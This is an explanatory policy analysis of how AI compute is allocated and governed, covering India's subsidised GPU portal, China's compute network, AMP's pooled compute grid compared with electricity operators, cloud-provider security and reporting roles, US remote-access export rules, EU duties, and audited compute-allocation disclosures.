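Interviewees told Davies and Vipra that India had found it hard to define who should qualify and to distribute the compute fairly. In 2025, for instance, the government gave Sarvam AI, a start-up building a model for Indian languages, about 4,000 GPUs for six months, or more than 17 million GPU-hours. The same hours could have supplied over 100 projects the size of the example start-up's. As with very large projects in Britain, whether to concentrate processors in this way is a political choice that can't be settled by setting a price through a tender.

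By late 2025 companies had agreed to supply about 38,000 GPUs, at an average price after subsidy of about 65 rupees an hour. Like the number of products listed on China's platform, the GPU count doesn't measure use. If the programme's whole $600 million budget went on 40% subsidies at the first round's average price, it would cover about 1.1 billion GPU-hours, enough to run 38,000 GPUs continuously for more than three years.

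### Standards compared with subsidies

| | China's computing network | IndiaAI compute portal |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the machines? | Telecoms companies, clouds, specialist firms and local governments | Companies that qualified through the tender |
| Who decides? | Providers choose what to offer, and ministries set the standards | Companies choose whether to bid, and IndiaAI approves users |
| What do they share out, and by what rule? | Listed capacity, mainly by price | Subsidised GPU-hours, by review of each project |
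| How do they settle conflicts? | Through contracts, with common rules still to come | Through the tender terms and contracts |
| What happens to those who break the rules? | Regulators enforce energy and security rules, but staying out carries no penalty | The government can withhold the subsidy |

China's approach suits a country with many idle machines whose owners and customers can't find each other. Once a standard exists, it costs little per user, and customers can use it without official approval. India's approach suits a country where users know what they want but can't afford it. The government also knows what its money buys, because a supplier that accepts the tender must provide approved users with a stated type of processor at a stated price.

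The two methods can work together. Davies and Vipra found Chinese cities offering vouchers that cut the cost of compute by 40–50%, about the same discount as India's. A small company might try an unfamiliar chip if it had a voucher, particularly one that also covered the cost of adapting software. But when a city owns a half-empty centre, its vouchers can also hide a bad investment by raising the centre's utilisation at taxpayers' expense.

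While they last, India's tender contracts protect users from rising GPU prices better than China's platforms do, because a Chinese provider can raise its price or stop listing its machines. If the market rate for a GPU climbs from 116 rupees an hour to 160, an Indian supplier selling at the old tender price earns 44 rupees an hour less than the market rate. It will honour its contract if the penalties are high enough, but it has little reason to offer more machines in the next round unless the government accepts a higher price. The government then has to decide whether to pay more per hour or support fewer projects.

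## A private grid operator for AI compute: AMP and National Compute

India's government helps approved users pay for GPUs, and China's ministries write standards that help customers find them. In the United States, a private company called AMP is trying to build a business by gathering capacity from many data centres and sharing it among AI developers. Its founder, Anjney Midha, is a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and an early investor in Anthropic. He describes AMP as an independent system operator, the role that PJM, an American grid operator, has in electricity.

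### What an independent system operator does

PJM is an independent, non-governmental body whose grid serves 65 million people, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Power plants offer it electricity at stated prices, and it accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets demand. Suppose a region needs 900 megawatts and four plants make offers:

| Plant | Capacity (MW) | Offer per megawatt-hour | Output the operator accepts (MW) |
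|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 300 | $0 | 300 |
| Nuclear | 400 | $10 | 400 |
| Gas | 300 | $40 | 200 |
| Oil | 200 | $150 | 0 |

The gas plant is the most expensive one the region needs, so its $40 offer sets the price all running plants receive. In practice, prices also vary by location because power lines have limited capacity.

The idle 300 megawatts of gas and oil serve as a reserve. If the nuclear plant failed, the region would lose 400 megawatts and fall 100 short. Operators try to hold reserves at least as large as their biggest single source, so this region's operator might pay a factory to stand ready to cut its demand by 100 megawatts. If the reserves run out, the operator follows rules written in advance. Customers who accepted interruptions in exchange for a discount lose power first. As a last resort, utilities cut off neighbourhoods in turn.

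These decisions move large sums between companies, so the operator has to be neutral. When FERC, the federal energy regulator, set out its principles for system operators in 1996, it wanted neither the operator nor its employees to have a financial interest in how any market participant performed. PJM's members, who include plant owners, utilities and large customers, can propose rules. In spring 2026, for example, McDewell (2026), in *Proposal for Serving Large Loads*, suggested adapting an existing PJM rule so that large new electricity users would have to plan for their own growth and bring matching capacity. (He was presenting for a power organisation that is also called AMP but has no connection with Midha's.)

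FERC has authority over PJM's rules, so people who dislike how PJM plans the grid can complain to FERC. Hayes, who runs the campaign group Americans for a Clean Energy Grid, wants FERC to do more to ensure that operators plan enough power lines in time and charge those who benefit from them.

### Midha's plan for AMP

AMP owns no data centres or GPUs. It pools capacity from several clouds and allocates it to research teams, an arrangement Midha describes as "kind of like a dorm meal plan" in Sources' *The 'AI Coachella' prof's plan for the data center backlash*. Each member has a guaranteed base load and can draw more for short periods. In *The Professor of Outputmaxxing*, a June 2026 interview with Latent Space, Midha says two of AMP's engineers built a similar system at Google. Teams there had guaranteed capacity for routine work and spent credits to push extra jobs ahead of other teams'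 interruptible ones.

AMP has raised more than $1.3 billion from Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and several cloud companies, according to The Star's *Startup raises US$1.3bil for an AI ‘grid’* (2026). Start-ups that join can use the pool of compute and in return contribute money or something else, such as training data or their models' code. Non-cash contributions will be hard to price, because a company that shares voice recordings and one that shares a chemistry model would have to agree on how many GPU-hours each contribution is worth.

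Early members include Periodic Labs, which uses AI for scientific discovery, and ElevenLabs, which generates voices. PulseAugur's *Amp raises $1.3B for AI compute grid* also lists the French developer Mistral and the image-model company Black Forest Labs. Midha told Latent Space that AMP had also set aside a couple of thousand H100s for non-profit users such as university laboratories. He hopes to create an open protocol that anyone can use to buy or supply compute, but for now AMP works with laboratories, universities and other parties it trusts.

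AMP's published capacity figures are mostly plans. PulseAugur reports a goal of 1.9 gigawatts over five years. In June Midha described a permanent base of 1.2 gigawatts, which he valued at about $40 billion of cloud spending, but he added that AMP had not secured all of it. In the spring AMP had thousands of chips running and expected several hundred megawatts by the end of the year. OpenAI's Abilene site uses roughly 2 kilowatts per GB200 chip. At that rate, 1.2 gigawatts would run about 600,000 of them.

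The $1.3 billion would cover about 3% of that $40 billion. The Information reported that Midha had been trying to raise more than $10 billion, but even $10 billion would cover only a quarter. AMP therefore depends on members who commit to pay for compute over several years, or on lenders who trust those commitments.

### Contributed capacity and pricing

AMP pools idle capacity from data centres and independent laboratories, and data-centre operators can sell their excess through the pool for profit, according to LeoDex's *AMP PBC Raises $1.3B for GPU Utility Grid to Democratize AI Compute*. A contributor would probably keep some machines for its own use. For example, a laboratory with 1,000 processors might contribute 400, run its daily work on the other 600, and apply to the pool when it needed 1,500. The contract would have to specify how quickly the laboratory could recover its 400, since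 the borrower may be in the middle of a training run.

A shared pool could charge for completed work instead of hours, so that customers wouldn't pay more when their jobs are placed badly. In Fluidstack's test of a 256-GPU job, each training step took 53% longer on scattered GPUs than on well-connected ones. Under hourly pricing, a customer given the scattered GPUs would pay 53% more to train the same model. If the pool charged per step, the operator would bear that cost and have a reason to place the job better.

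But slow work isn't always the operator's fault. A customer with badly written software could occupy 256 GPUs for a week and complete very little. If the operator charged only for useful results, it would lose money on that customer and might start refusing experimental work. It could instead charge for arithmetic operations, as one Chinese cloud does, but it would need to separate useful operations from wasted ones. Either way, the price would have to exclude work lost when the scheduler interrupts a job, or customers would pay twice for the same steps.

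### Rents and idle capacity in 2026

AMP launched while GPU rents were rising. ValueTheMarkets' *Revolutionizing AI Compute* puts the rent for certain GPUs at around $4.89 an hour, about twice the price in early 2026. LeoDex also reports that rents have doubled since January. Both articles are about AMP and may rely on the same original figure, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Midha's June interview includes an example at $4 an hour, which at least suggests the price is in the right range. At $4.89, the 168,000 GPU-hours in the earlier example would cost a start-up about $820,000, compared with about $410,000 before the rise.

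Midha argues that small laboratories pay even more than the advertised rent because suppliers require long contracts. The laboratories have to rent enough computing capacity for their busiest weeks and leave some of it unused the rest of the time. AMP estimates that 30–40% of the capacity inside independent AI laboratories is idle. Midha gives a range of 30–50% in the Odd Lots podcast episode *Anjney Midha's Plan to Radically Lower the Price of Compute* (2026). These are the company's own figures, and it sells a remedy for this problem. If 35% of the hours rented at $4.89 went unused, each hour used would cost $7.52.

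In the same podcast, Midha makes the much larger claim that better software could raise utilisation from 60% to more than 95%, and so cut the real price of an hour from $25–28 to the advertised $2.50. The utilisation and price figures are inconsistent if both assume the same kind of utilisation. At 60%, the real price of an hour advertised at $2.50 is $4.17. It would be $25 only if the buyer used a tenth of what they paid for.

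Midha may be combining two measures that he separates in the Latent Space interview. Node allocation is the share of processors that have a job, and he says Google treated 95% as an outage. Model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU, is the share of a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic that goes into the model. He puts the best current results at 60–70%, while the interview's introduction suggests that xAI may have been below 10%. At 10% MFU, a $2.50 hour does cost $25 per hour of peak arithmetic. But no laboratory reaches the theoretical peak, and even at 65% the figure would be $3.85.

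A shared pool directly improves only node allocation, by giving empty processors other jobs. It can't by itself make a laboratory's training code run faster. AMP's engineers could help members with their code, as any good cloud company could, and a price per completed step would give them a reason to. So most of the drop from $25 to $2.50 would have to come from better engineering, and only the smaller part could come from filling empty machines.

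### How pooling reduces the capacity needed

Midha explains pooling with the example of a steel factory that needs extra power at night and a shoe mill that needs it by day. If each has its own generator, both generators are partly idle, but shared equipment can serve both peaks.

The same saving is possible with processors. Suppose three companies each need 200 processors for daily work and 1,000 for one week in four, when they train a new model:

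| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Capacity needed alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Company B | 200 | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Company C | 200 | 200 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 600 | 3,000 |

Separately they need 3,000 processors and use 40% of them on average. Together they need 1,400 and use 86%. At $4.89 an hour each, renting 1,600 fewer processors saves them about $1.3 million a week.

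In general, if company i needs dᵢ(t) processors at time t, a pool needs the highest total at any one time, and separate clusters need the sum of each company's own highest demand:

maxₜ Σᵢ dᵢ(t) ≤ Σᵢ maxₜ dᵢ(t)

The two sides are equal when every company peaks at once. If A, B and C all train in week 1, the pool needs 3,000 processors, as many as they would rent in total if each rented separately, so the scheduler they paid for saves them nothing.

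Real demand usually falls somewhere between these extremes. If each company picked its training week at random, then in sixteen months, on average, all three would choose different weeks in six, two would choose the same week in nine, and all three would choose the same week in one. The pool would need 2,200 processors when two companies coincide. A pool of that size would therefore be large enough in fifteen months out of sixteen, and would be 27% smaller than three separate clusters.

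Adding members saves many processors if their demands are independent. A hundred such companies would need 100,000 processors if each had its own supply. Their average total demand is 40,000, and a safety margin of two standard deviations brings the pool to about 47,000. But if the correlation between any two companies' demand is 0.5, a margin of two standard deviations brings the pool to about 89,000. Adding more companies of the same kind would then save very little.

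AI developers have several reasons to need extra compute at the same time, such as wanting the same new chips and responding to the same rival products. Midha said in June that AMP had expected to have plenty of spare capacity by the end of the year, but within about six weeks it was "all gone". Founders who had raised billions of dollars were texting him to ask for 50 nodes. He estimated that members would need roughly 6 gigawatts for spikes in demand over four years, five times the planned base load. That is more than half the power that all the world's AI chips required in early 2026.

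A broader mix of members would help spread out demand. A voice company needs most of its compute during the day, when its customers are awake, while a science laboratory can run simulations at night. European and American products also have different busy hours. However, this only helps with peaks that last for hours. It would not help if every member wanted to train for three months after a new chip arrived.

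### Where electricity and compute differ

Midha acknowledges that compute, unlike electricity, is not interchangeable, and that pools of it are stranded "all over the place". AI developers have to care where their jobs run because chips, networks and software differ between clusters, and the law may keep a hospital's data away from the cheapest site.

Some standards already help. Midha cites MatX, an AI chip start-up that built its equipment to fit Nvidia's published data-centre design, so an operator can install MatX's racks in a site planned for Nvidia's. This solves the problem of power, space and connections, but customers still have to get their software running on a different chip.

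An electricity operator's main task also differs from a compute operator's. PJM ranks suppliers because gas and wind plants have very different running costs. A GPU costs little to run once an owner has bought it. A chip that draws 2 kilowatts uses about 16 cents of electricity an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly 3% of a $4.89 hourly rent. Nearly every owner would rather run its machines than leave them idle, so ranking them by running cost would achieve little. The difficult decision is which user should go first. Google used credits to decide this, but a grid with separate companies would have to use prices, contracts or somebody's judgement.

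Compute is easier to manage than electricity in that a shortage does less damage. Supply and demand on an electricity grid must match from second to second, and a serious mismatch can black out a region. When a compute pool runs short, jobs wait in a queue. A researcher may lose a week and a company may lose customers, but the other machines keep working. A compute operator can therefore manage with smaller reserves, but it also has a weaker case than PJM for compulsory powers.

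No regulator gives AMP the authority that FERC gives PJM. A data-centre owner who dislikes AMP's terms can sell to someone else, and a member who breaks the rules faces only the penalties in its contract, such as a fee or loss of access. Customers who think AMP's rules are unfair can complain to AMP or sue under their contract, but they can't ask an energy regulator to replace the rules.

AMP also has a different commercial role from PJM, which runs a market between buyers and sellers without taking either side. AMP buys compute and resells it. Liam Fedus, the chief executive of Periodic Labs, said in a New York Times article republished by The Star that the coalition's ultimate value was collective bargaining. He expects AMP to get better terms from data centres by negotiating for many start-ups together. This service is useful, but it is what a buyers' cooperative does, since a neutral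 operator couldn't bargain for lower prices on behalf of one side of its own market.

Buying in bulk also exposes AMP to falling prices, a risk that an electricity operator doesn't face if it owns no power. Suppose AMP rents 1,000 GPUs for four years at $4.89 an hour and the market price then falls back to half that. Members without long commitments could leave for cheaper suppliers. AMP would have to cut its own price to keep the machines busy, losing about $21 million a year. It might then press members to sign the long, inflexible contracts it was founded to replace.

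### AMP's investments and its neutrality

AMP's parent company also owns an investment business called Foundry, which funds AI laboratories and helps start new ones. Companies in its portfolio get compute at cost. Sources reports that AMP resells any excess at "a modest profit". Outside companies therefore pay more than portfolio companies, and the word "excess" suggests that they also get only what the portfolio companies don't need.

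Midha has personal ties to some of the companies that use the pool. He helped start Periodic Labs, where he spends three days a week, and he sits on Mistral's board. AMP's fund also invested a few hundred million dollars in Anthropic in 2026. Some of AMP's own investors are cloud companies that might sell to it.

AMP could be strongly tempted to favor start-ups it partly owns. Suppose it owns 10% of a start-up worth $2 billion, and both that start-up and an outsider want 1,000 GPUs next week. Selling the week to the outsider at a 5% margin would earn AMP about $41,000. If the extra week helped the start-up finish a model that raised the company's value by 5%, AMP's stake would gain $10 million. A fair-minded manager might still choose the outsider, but the outsider could not tell whether the decision was fair. FERC's principle for electricity operators removes this problem by forbidding them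 from holding such stakes.

Midha replies that the grids that lasted longest never owned their own assets, and AMP likewise owns no machines. It therefore has no hardware of its own to favour, but a stake in the users creates another conflict of interest. Midha also points out that AMP is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors pursue a social purpose as well as profit. They may therefore treat outsiders equally, but they aren't required to stop favouring their own companies when that is profitable.

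The Latent Space interviewer asked why AMP would be better aligned with AI laboratories than a company that owns everything from chips to models. Midha replied that integration and pooling are different ways to use machines well, and that AMP had chosen pooling, which works across many clouds and makes of chip. The interviewer also mentioned the criticism that Google's internal credit market spread processors among many projects instead of concentrating them on one, and that Google therefore missed the chance to build GPT first. Midha answered by describing AMP's structure, which he modelled on Alphabet, Google's parent company. AMP's investment arm can support researchers whose projects a large company has dropped.

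He defends that arm mainly on the grounds of public benefit. He says Google DeepMind holds back papers for six months and never publishes those that its business staff find valuable, so the rest of the world loses useful research. Funding the researchers to work independently could release some of it. Even if he is right, this is a reason to invest in new laboratories, but it doesn't explain why the investor should also decide who gets scarce compute.

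The best argument for combining the two businesses is that a pool requires billions of dollars before it exists, and investors may commit that money only if their companies get priority. A private club that buys compute for its members and openly favours them does not harm anyone who can buy elsewhere. It becomes a problem when it calls itself an independent operator or grows so large that outsiders have few other places to buy compute.

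### Equal-access rules for clouds

The largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers, have the same conflict on a much larger scale. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, found that hyperscalers had given large companies they had invested in priority for scarce chips over smaller start-ups, according to Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing*. Start-ups in that position may not know why they are waiting. The FTC's finding is more direct evidence of favouritism among outside customers than Google's policy of serving its own laboratory first.

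The big cloud providers can also be expensive to leave. They let customers move data in for free but can charge thousands of dollars to move it out. These fees would hinder a grid like AMP's, because if a member's data is in one cloud and the idle processors are in another, the fee may cancel the saving from using them.

Besides the structural separation and neutrality rules mentioned in the first section, the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator proposes portability and interoperability rules that would make it easier to move data and software to a competitor.

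A neutrality rule has to allow reasonable differences in terms. A developer that commits to four years of payments reduces the supplier's risk and can fairly get a lower price than one that buys compute for a week. Electricity companies likewise charge less for power they can interrupt. The rule would therefore apply to customers who accept the same commitment and the same risk of interruption, and forbid the supplier from giving some of them better terms because it owns shares in them. AMP sells to its portfolio companies at cost and to others at a profit, which would probably break this rule unless the portfolio companies also took on larger commitments.

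Regulators would have good reason to start with the hyperscalers, because AMP was running only thousands of chips in the spring, and detailed utility rules could burden a small company more than they help its customers. But AMP aims to pool 1.9 gigawatts over five years, and separating the operator from the investment business would be easier before members depend on both.

A neutral operator would need another source of income. It could charge the companies that use its services, as PJM does to cover its costs. A 2% fee on the $40 billion of cloud spending that Midha associates with 1.2 gigawatts would bring in $800 million. That could pay for a scheduler and the staff to run it, but it wouldn't guarantee the long contracts with data centres, so the members or their lenders would have to take on that risk.

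## Enforcing security rules through compute providers and auditors

A neutral operator could allocate every processor fairly and still rent some of them to a customer who uses them to steal data or train a prohibited model. Security rules for shared compute have three separate aims:

- protecting customers from one another, so that the start-up in the earlier example can't read the agency's hospital records when its turn on the machines begins
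- protecting AI models from theft by hackers, rival developers or foreign governments
- preventing forbidden uses, such as training a very large model without notifying the government where the law requires it

Customers will pay for protection from thieves and from other customers on the same hardware. A provider isolates each customer's work much as an operating system keeps programs apart, and the data are safer when the provider's own staff can see less. Enforcing a ban on certain uses, however, requires somebody to find out what the customer is doing, which the customer may not want.

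### Four roles for compute providers

Governments that regulate AI often depend on developers to report on themselves. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) proposes using compute providers as a check on them, because most leading developers work with a few large cloud companies or belong to one. Airlines and banks already have similar duties. Airlines must identify passengers and refuse to board some of them, and banks must keep records, identify customers and stop illegal payments.

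The proposal gives providers four roles:

| Role | What the provider does | What was technically possible in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Guards buildings, hardware and networks | Enough to stop opportunistic attackers, but not state-backed hackers |
| Record keeper | Keeps data on who used which machines and for how long | Already routine |
| Verifier | Checks customers' identities and the type and size of large jobs | Probably feasible, except for checks on particular code or data |
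| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off compute | Easy for a whole account, not yet possible for a particular model |

Compute providers and their customers share the work of preventing theft. The provider handles locks, firmware and firewalls, while the customer decides which employees can open which files. The provider's measures won't protect a customer whose employee gives away a password.

Record keeping mostly means storing what the provider already collects for billing. If a model later causes harm, investigators can use the records to trace the company that trained it.

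Verification takes more effort. Suppose the law requires developers to notify the government before any training run above a certain size, and a customer with 20,000 processors declares it is training several small models. The provider compares the declaration with the customer's usage and asks for an explanation if the two don't match.

If the customer's explanation is unconvincing, the provider can report the customer, stop one job, reduce the number of processors the customer can use, or close the account. Heim and colleagues want to keep checking separate from punishing. The police may have evidence that the provider never sees, and a provider that finds a minor breach can report it without cutting off the customer.

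### What a provider can see without reading customers' data

Providers collect a lot of information that doesn't reveal the content of a customer's work. Heim and colleagues sort it by how useful it is and how easily a customer could disguise it.

| Information | What it helps to establish | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details and internet addresses | Who the customer is | Often |
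| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Type and size of the work | Hardly at all |
| Electricity use and network traffic in the cluster | Type and size of the work | Partly, but the work probably slows down |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Type and size of the work | Partly, but the work probably slows down |
| Code, training data and settings | What the job actually does | Providers don't normally collect this |

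Training a leading model produces a recognisable pattern of computing use. In 2024, such a run would use tens of thousands of processors, keep them busy at a fairly constant rate, send data between them in regular patterns and exchange little data with the internet. Six commercial providers told researchers that they often already collect data on this kind of use to improve their services.

Software can learn to recognise these patterns. One program was 95% accurate at identifying which of ten model designs an AI job used, based on records of more than 3,000 jobs from a cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some researchers have had similar success using only electricity consumption. These tests were probably easier than real conditions, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and had no reason to disguise them.

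Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs in a year, the law covers 20 of them, and the software judges 95% of each group correctly. It would flag 19 of the 20 covered jobs and 49 of the other 980, so nearly three quarters of its alarms would be false. Halting 20,000 GPUs for a day over a false alarm would waste 480,000 GPU-hours, worth about $2.3 million at the hourly rent of $4.89 quoted for 2026. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest combining the software with customers' own declarations and having people follow up on uncertain cases.

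None of this information shows what a model is for. A model that designs vaccines and one that designs toxins could use the same amount of electricity. A provider would have to look at the customer's files to check the training data. Confidential computing, which uses a protected area of the hardware, may eventually let a customer prove one fact about a job, such as that it ran a required safety test, while keeping the rest secret.

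### Estimating the size of a training run

Several AI rules apply only above a certain number of training operations. Heim and colleagues use the term compute accounting for estimating that number from outside. The simplest estimate multiplies four quantities:

operations = processors × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation here means the share of peak speed that the job achieves. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 30 days, or about 2.6 × 10^6 seconds. Each chip can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second at its peak, and 40% utilisation gives the sustained speed assumed in the first section. The estimate is

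20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 operations

The provider knows from its bills how many processors the customer rented and for how long, and the manufacturer publishes their peak speed. Only utilisation is uncertain, and a rough figure is often enough. The European Union's threshold for its strictest rules on AI models is 10^25 operations. This customer could pass it at any utilisation above 19%, and few companies would pay for 20,000 processors and use less of their capacity than that.

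The same calculation can clear smaller customers without the provider learning anything more about them. In a month, 1,500 H100s couldn't reach 10^25 operations even at full speed with 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak rate.

For a large customer, total compute is only an upper limit on the size of any single job. The customer could have used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train one model, train ten smaller ones, or answer questions from the public. The provider needs the usage patterns or the customer's declaration to tell which.

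### Splitting work between providers

Suppose the same customer rents a third of its processors from each of three providers. Each provider estimates 6.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold, so it reports nothing, even though the total is twice the threshold. Criminals do something similar when they split one large payment into several small ones that banks don't have to report.

Splitting a training run across distant sites slows it down, but large developers can do it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, across multiple clusters. A developer using three unrelated clouds would probably have slower connections and lose more time.

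Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a standard form so that somebody can combine the figures. In practice, shared reporting would need:

- a common way to identify customers that traces each subsidiary to its ultimate owner
- a common unit, with an agreed peak speed for each chip and an agreed assumption about utilisation
- a reporting level well below the legal threshold, counted over the same period by everyone
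- a body that receives all the reports and keeps them confidential

China's compute network already gives machines common identifiers, but this scheme would need them for customers, who have more reason to hide.

The reporting level is difficult to set. If a customer divides a run of size T among n providers, at least one must supply T/n or more. To guarantee at least one report on a run of 10^25 operations, the level can be no higher than 3.3 × 10^24 if the run is divided among three providers, or 5 × 10^23 if it is divided among twenty. The start-up in the earlier example would reach the lower level if it kept its 1,000 processors for 15 days instead of a week. A level low enough to catch finely divided runs would therefore also produce reports on many harmless companies.

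### American rules on cloud customers

The United States has been trying to write rules of this kind for nearly six years. By December 2026 it had one for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, but no general rule requiring American cloud providers to check their foreign customers' identities.

On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Secretary to propose a know-your-customer rule for compute providers as a defence against foreign hackers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI added a requirement that providers report foreign customers who train powerful models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two in a proposed rule.

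Under that proposal, American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would verify the identity of foreign customers. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) notes that the Commerce Secretary could grant exemptions and ban or restrict customers from certain countries. A provider would have to report any transaction it knew could lead to the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a company couldn't avoid the reporting duty by deliberately staying ignorant.

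The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in June 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, still described a "glaring gap" in cloud oversight.

Export controls also had a gap. They restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them, had decided in 2009 and repeated in 2014 that renting out computing capacity was not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that a data centre could therefore legally rent chips to customers in countries that the chips could not be shipped to without a licence.

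In June 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed a bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), a report from the news agency IANS. The bill would help providers that already want to report, but would put no pressure on those that would rather not know about misuse.

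### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The bureau went much further with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November. Anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide a significant volume of compute to a company that is based in China or has its ultimate parent there. The rule also covers Macau and other countries under American arms embargoes.

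If a data centre begins serving such customers after delivery, its owner or operator needs a licence. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Data centres must also investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers, a form of know-your-customer check imposed through the supply of American chips.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Those chips would perform 9.6 × 10^24 operations in a year at 40% utilisation, just short of the EU threshold.

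The rule also adds up the compute in "linked data centers", which share work over a network as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the licence by spreading a customer's machines over several connected buildings. But a Chinese company that rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected operators might still stay below the threshold at each one.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shoppers and social media users see, are exempt. A data centre that relies on this exemption has to know what its customer is doing as well as who the customer is. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, runs recommender systems and also trains general AI models, so a data centre couldn't tell from the company's name alone whether the exemption applies.

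Data centres in the United States are outside the rule. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, that they provide about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips. ByteDance probably accounts for most of that. The group expected it to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000, though some of the machines may serve TikTok's American business. Even if each chip were only as fast as an H100, 60,000 would be nearly 80 times the volume that triggers the licence requirement abroad.

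Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. If he is right, it is hard to justify stricter rules for chips in Singapore than for chips in Virginia.

One possible justification is that American authorities can gather intelligence more easily at home. Rogelberg, drawing on work by the Carnegie Endowment, cites this as a likely reason Chinese companies prefer to rent elsewhere. The Carnegie article, Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026), still concludes that a policy of keeping frontier AI from China will eventually need some restriction on cloud access.

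### Duties in the European Union

The EU places its main duties on developers. Its AI Act imposes extra obligations on companies that offer general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

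Data-centre operators have a separate duty to report on energy. According to Heim and colleagues, this duty applies to sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment and covers electricity use and data traffic, among other things. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, a site with 250 GB200s would qualify. These reports could help a regulator notice a large cluster it didn't know about, but they don't show who is using the machines or what for.

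### Verified compute allocation disclosures

A cloud company can estimate how much compute a developer used, but only the developer knows everything it was used for. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, November 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute and let outside auditors check the reports. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, which wants companies to start "pacing", or deliberately delaying more capable systems. A company that promised to spend at most 20% of its compute on AI research would need a way to prove it had kept that promise.

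Lifland argues that almost any form of pacing short of switching off the processors needs such a system, because a company could always do prohibited work on unmonitored machines. He also thinks limiting only training runs would work badly, because researchers would keep improving their algorithms in the meantime and capability could jump when the next run began.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how the system might work. The company starts with a ledger that accounts for every GPU-hour. Each entry records the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the ledger also identifies the code and datasets. In one sample entry, a training job uses 96,000 GPU-hours on GB200 chips.

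When a finished model is running, the ledger entry records the model's name, the number of tokens and whether the results are used for training. It includes the transcript unless the company has promised the customer not to keep one. If a job or software agent starts other jobs, the ledger links them so that an auditor can follow the chain.

The company then converts all its chips to a common unit and classifies the work, using both AI and human reviewers. Dean and Larsen give an example for a company that isn't pacing:

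| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research that makes AI more capable | 64% |
| Serving customers, without using the results for training | 19% |
| Serving customers, and using the results for training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse by customers | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Capability work takes 66% of the total here because it includes the 2% that feeds back into training. In the example with pacing, capability work takes 20% and customers receive 51%.

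Dean and Larsen acknowledge that they can't define capability research precisely. They include any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. This broad definition makes it harder for companies to relabel capability research as safety research, but it could discourage useful safety research that also improves performance, since that work would count toward the same limit.

The company might publish its figures every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside capability research, picked at random in proportion to the compute they use. The sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one miscategorized project if such projects used 10% of the compute classed as outside capability research, and a 45% chance if they used 2%.

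As Lifland explains, auditors must confirm that the machines they can see are doing what a company claims, and that the company has no hidden machines. Providers' bills could help auditors look for hidden machines at OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute. Google owns its machines, so auditors would need other evidence there, such as chip purchases and electricity use.

Deliberate misreporting is the system's main weakness. Dean and Larsen don't consider their basic method strong enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then, but this is a forecast about a system they are still proposing.

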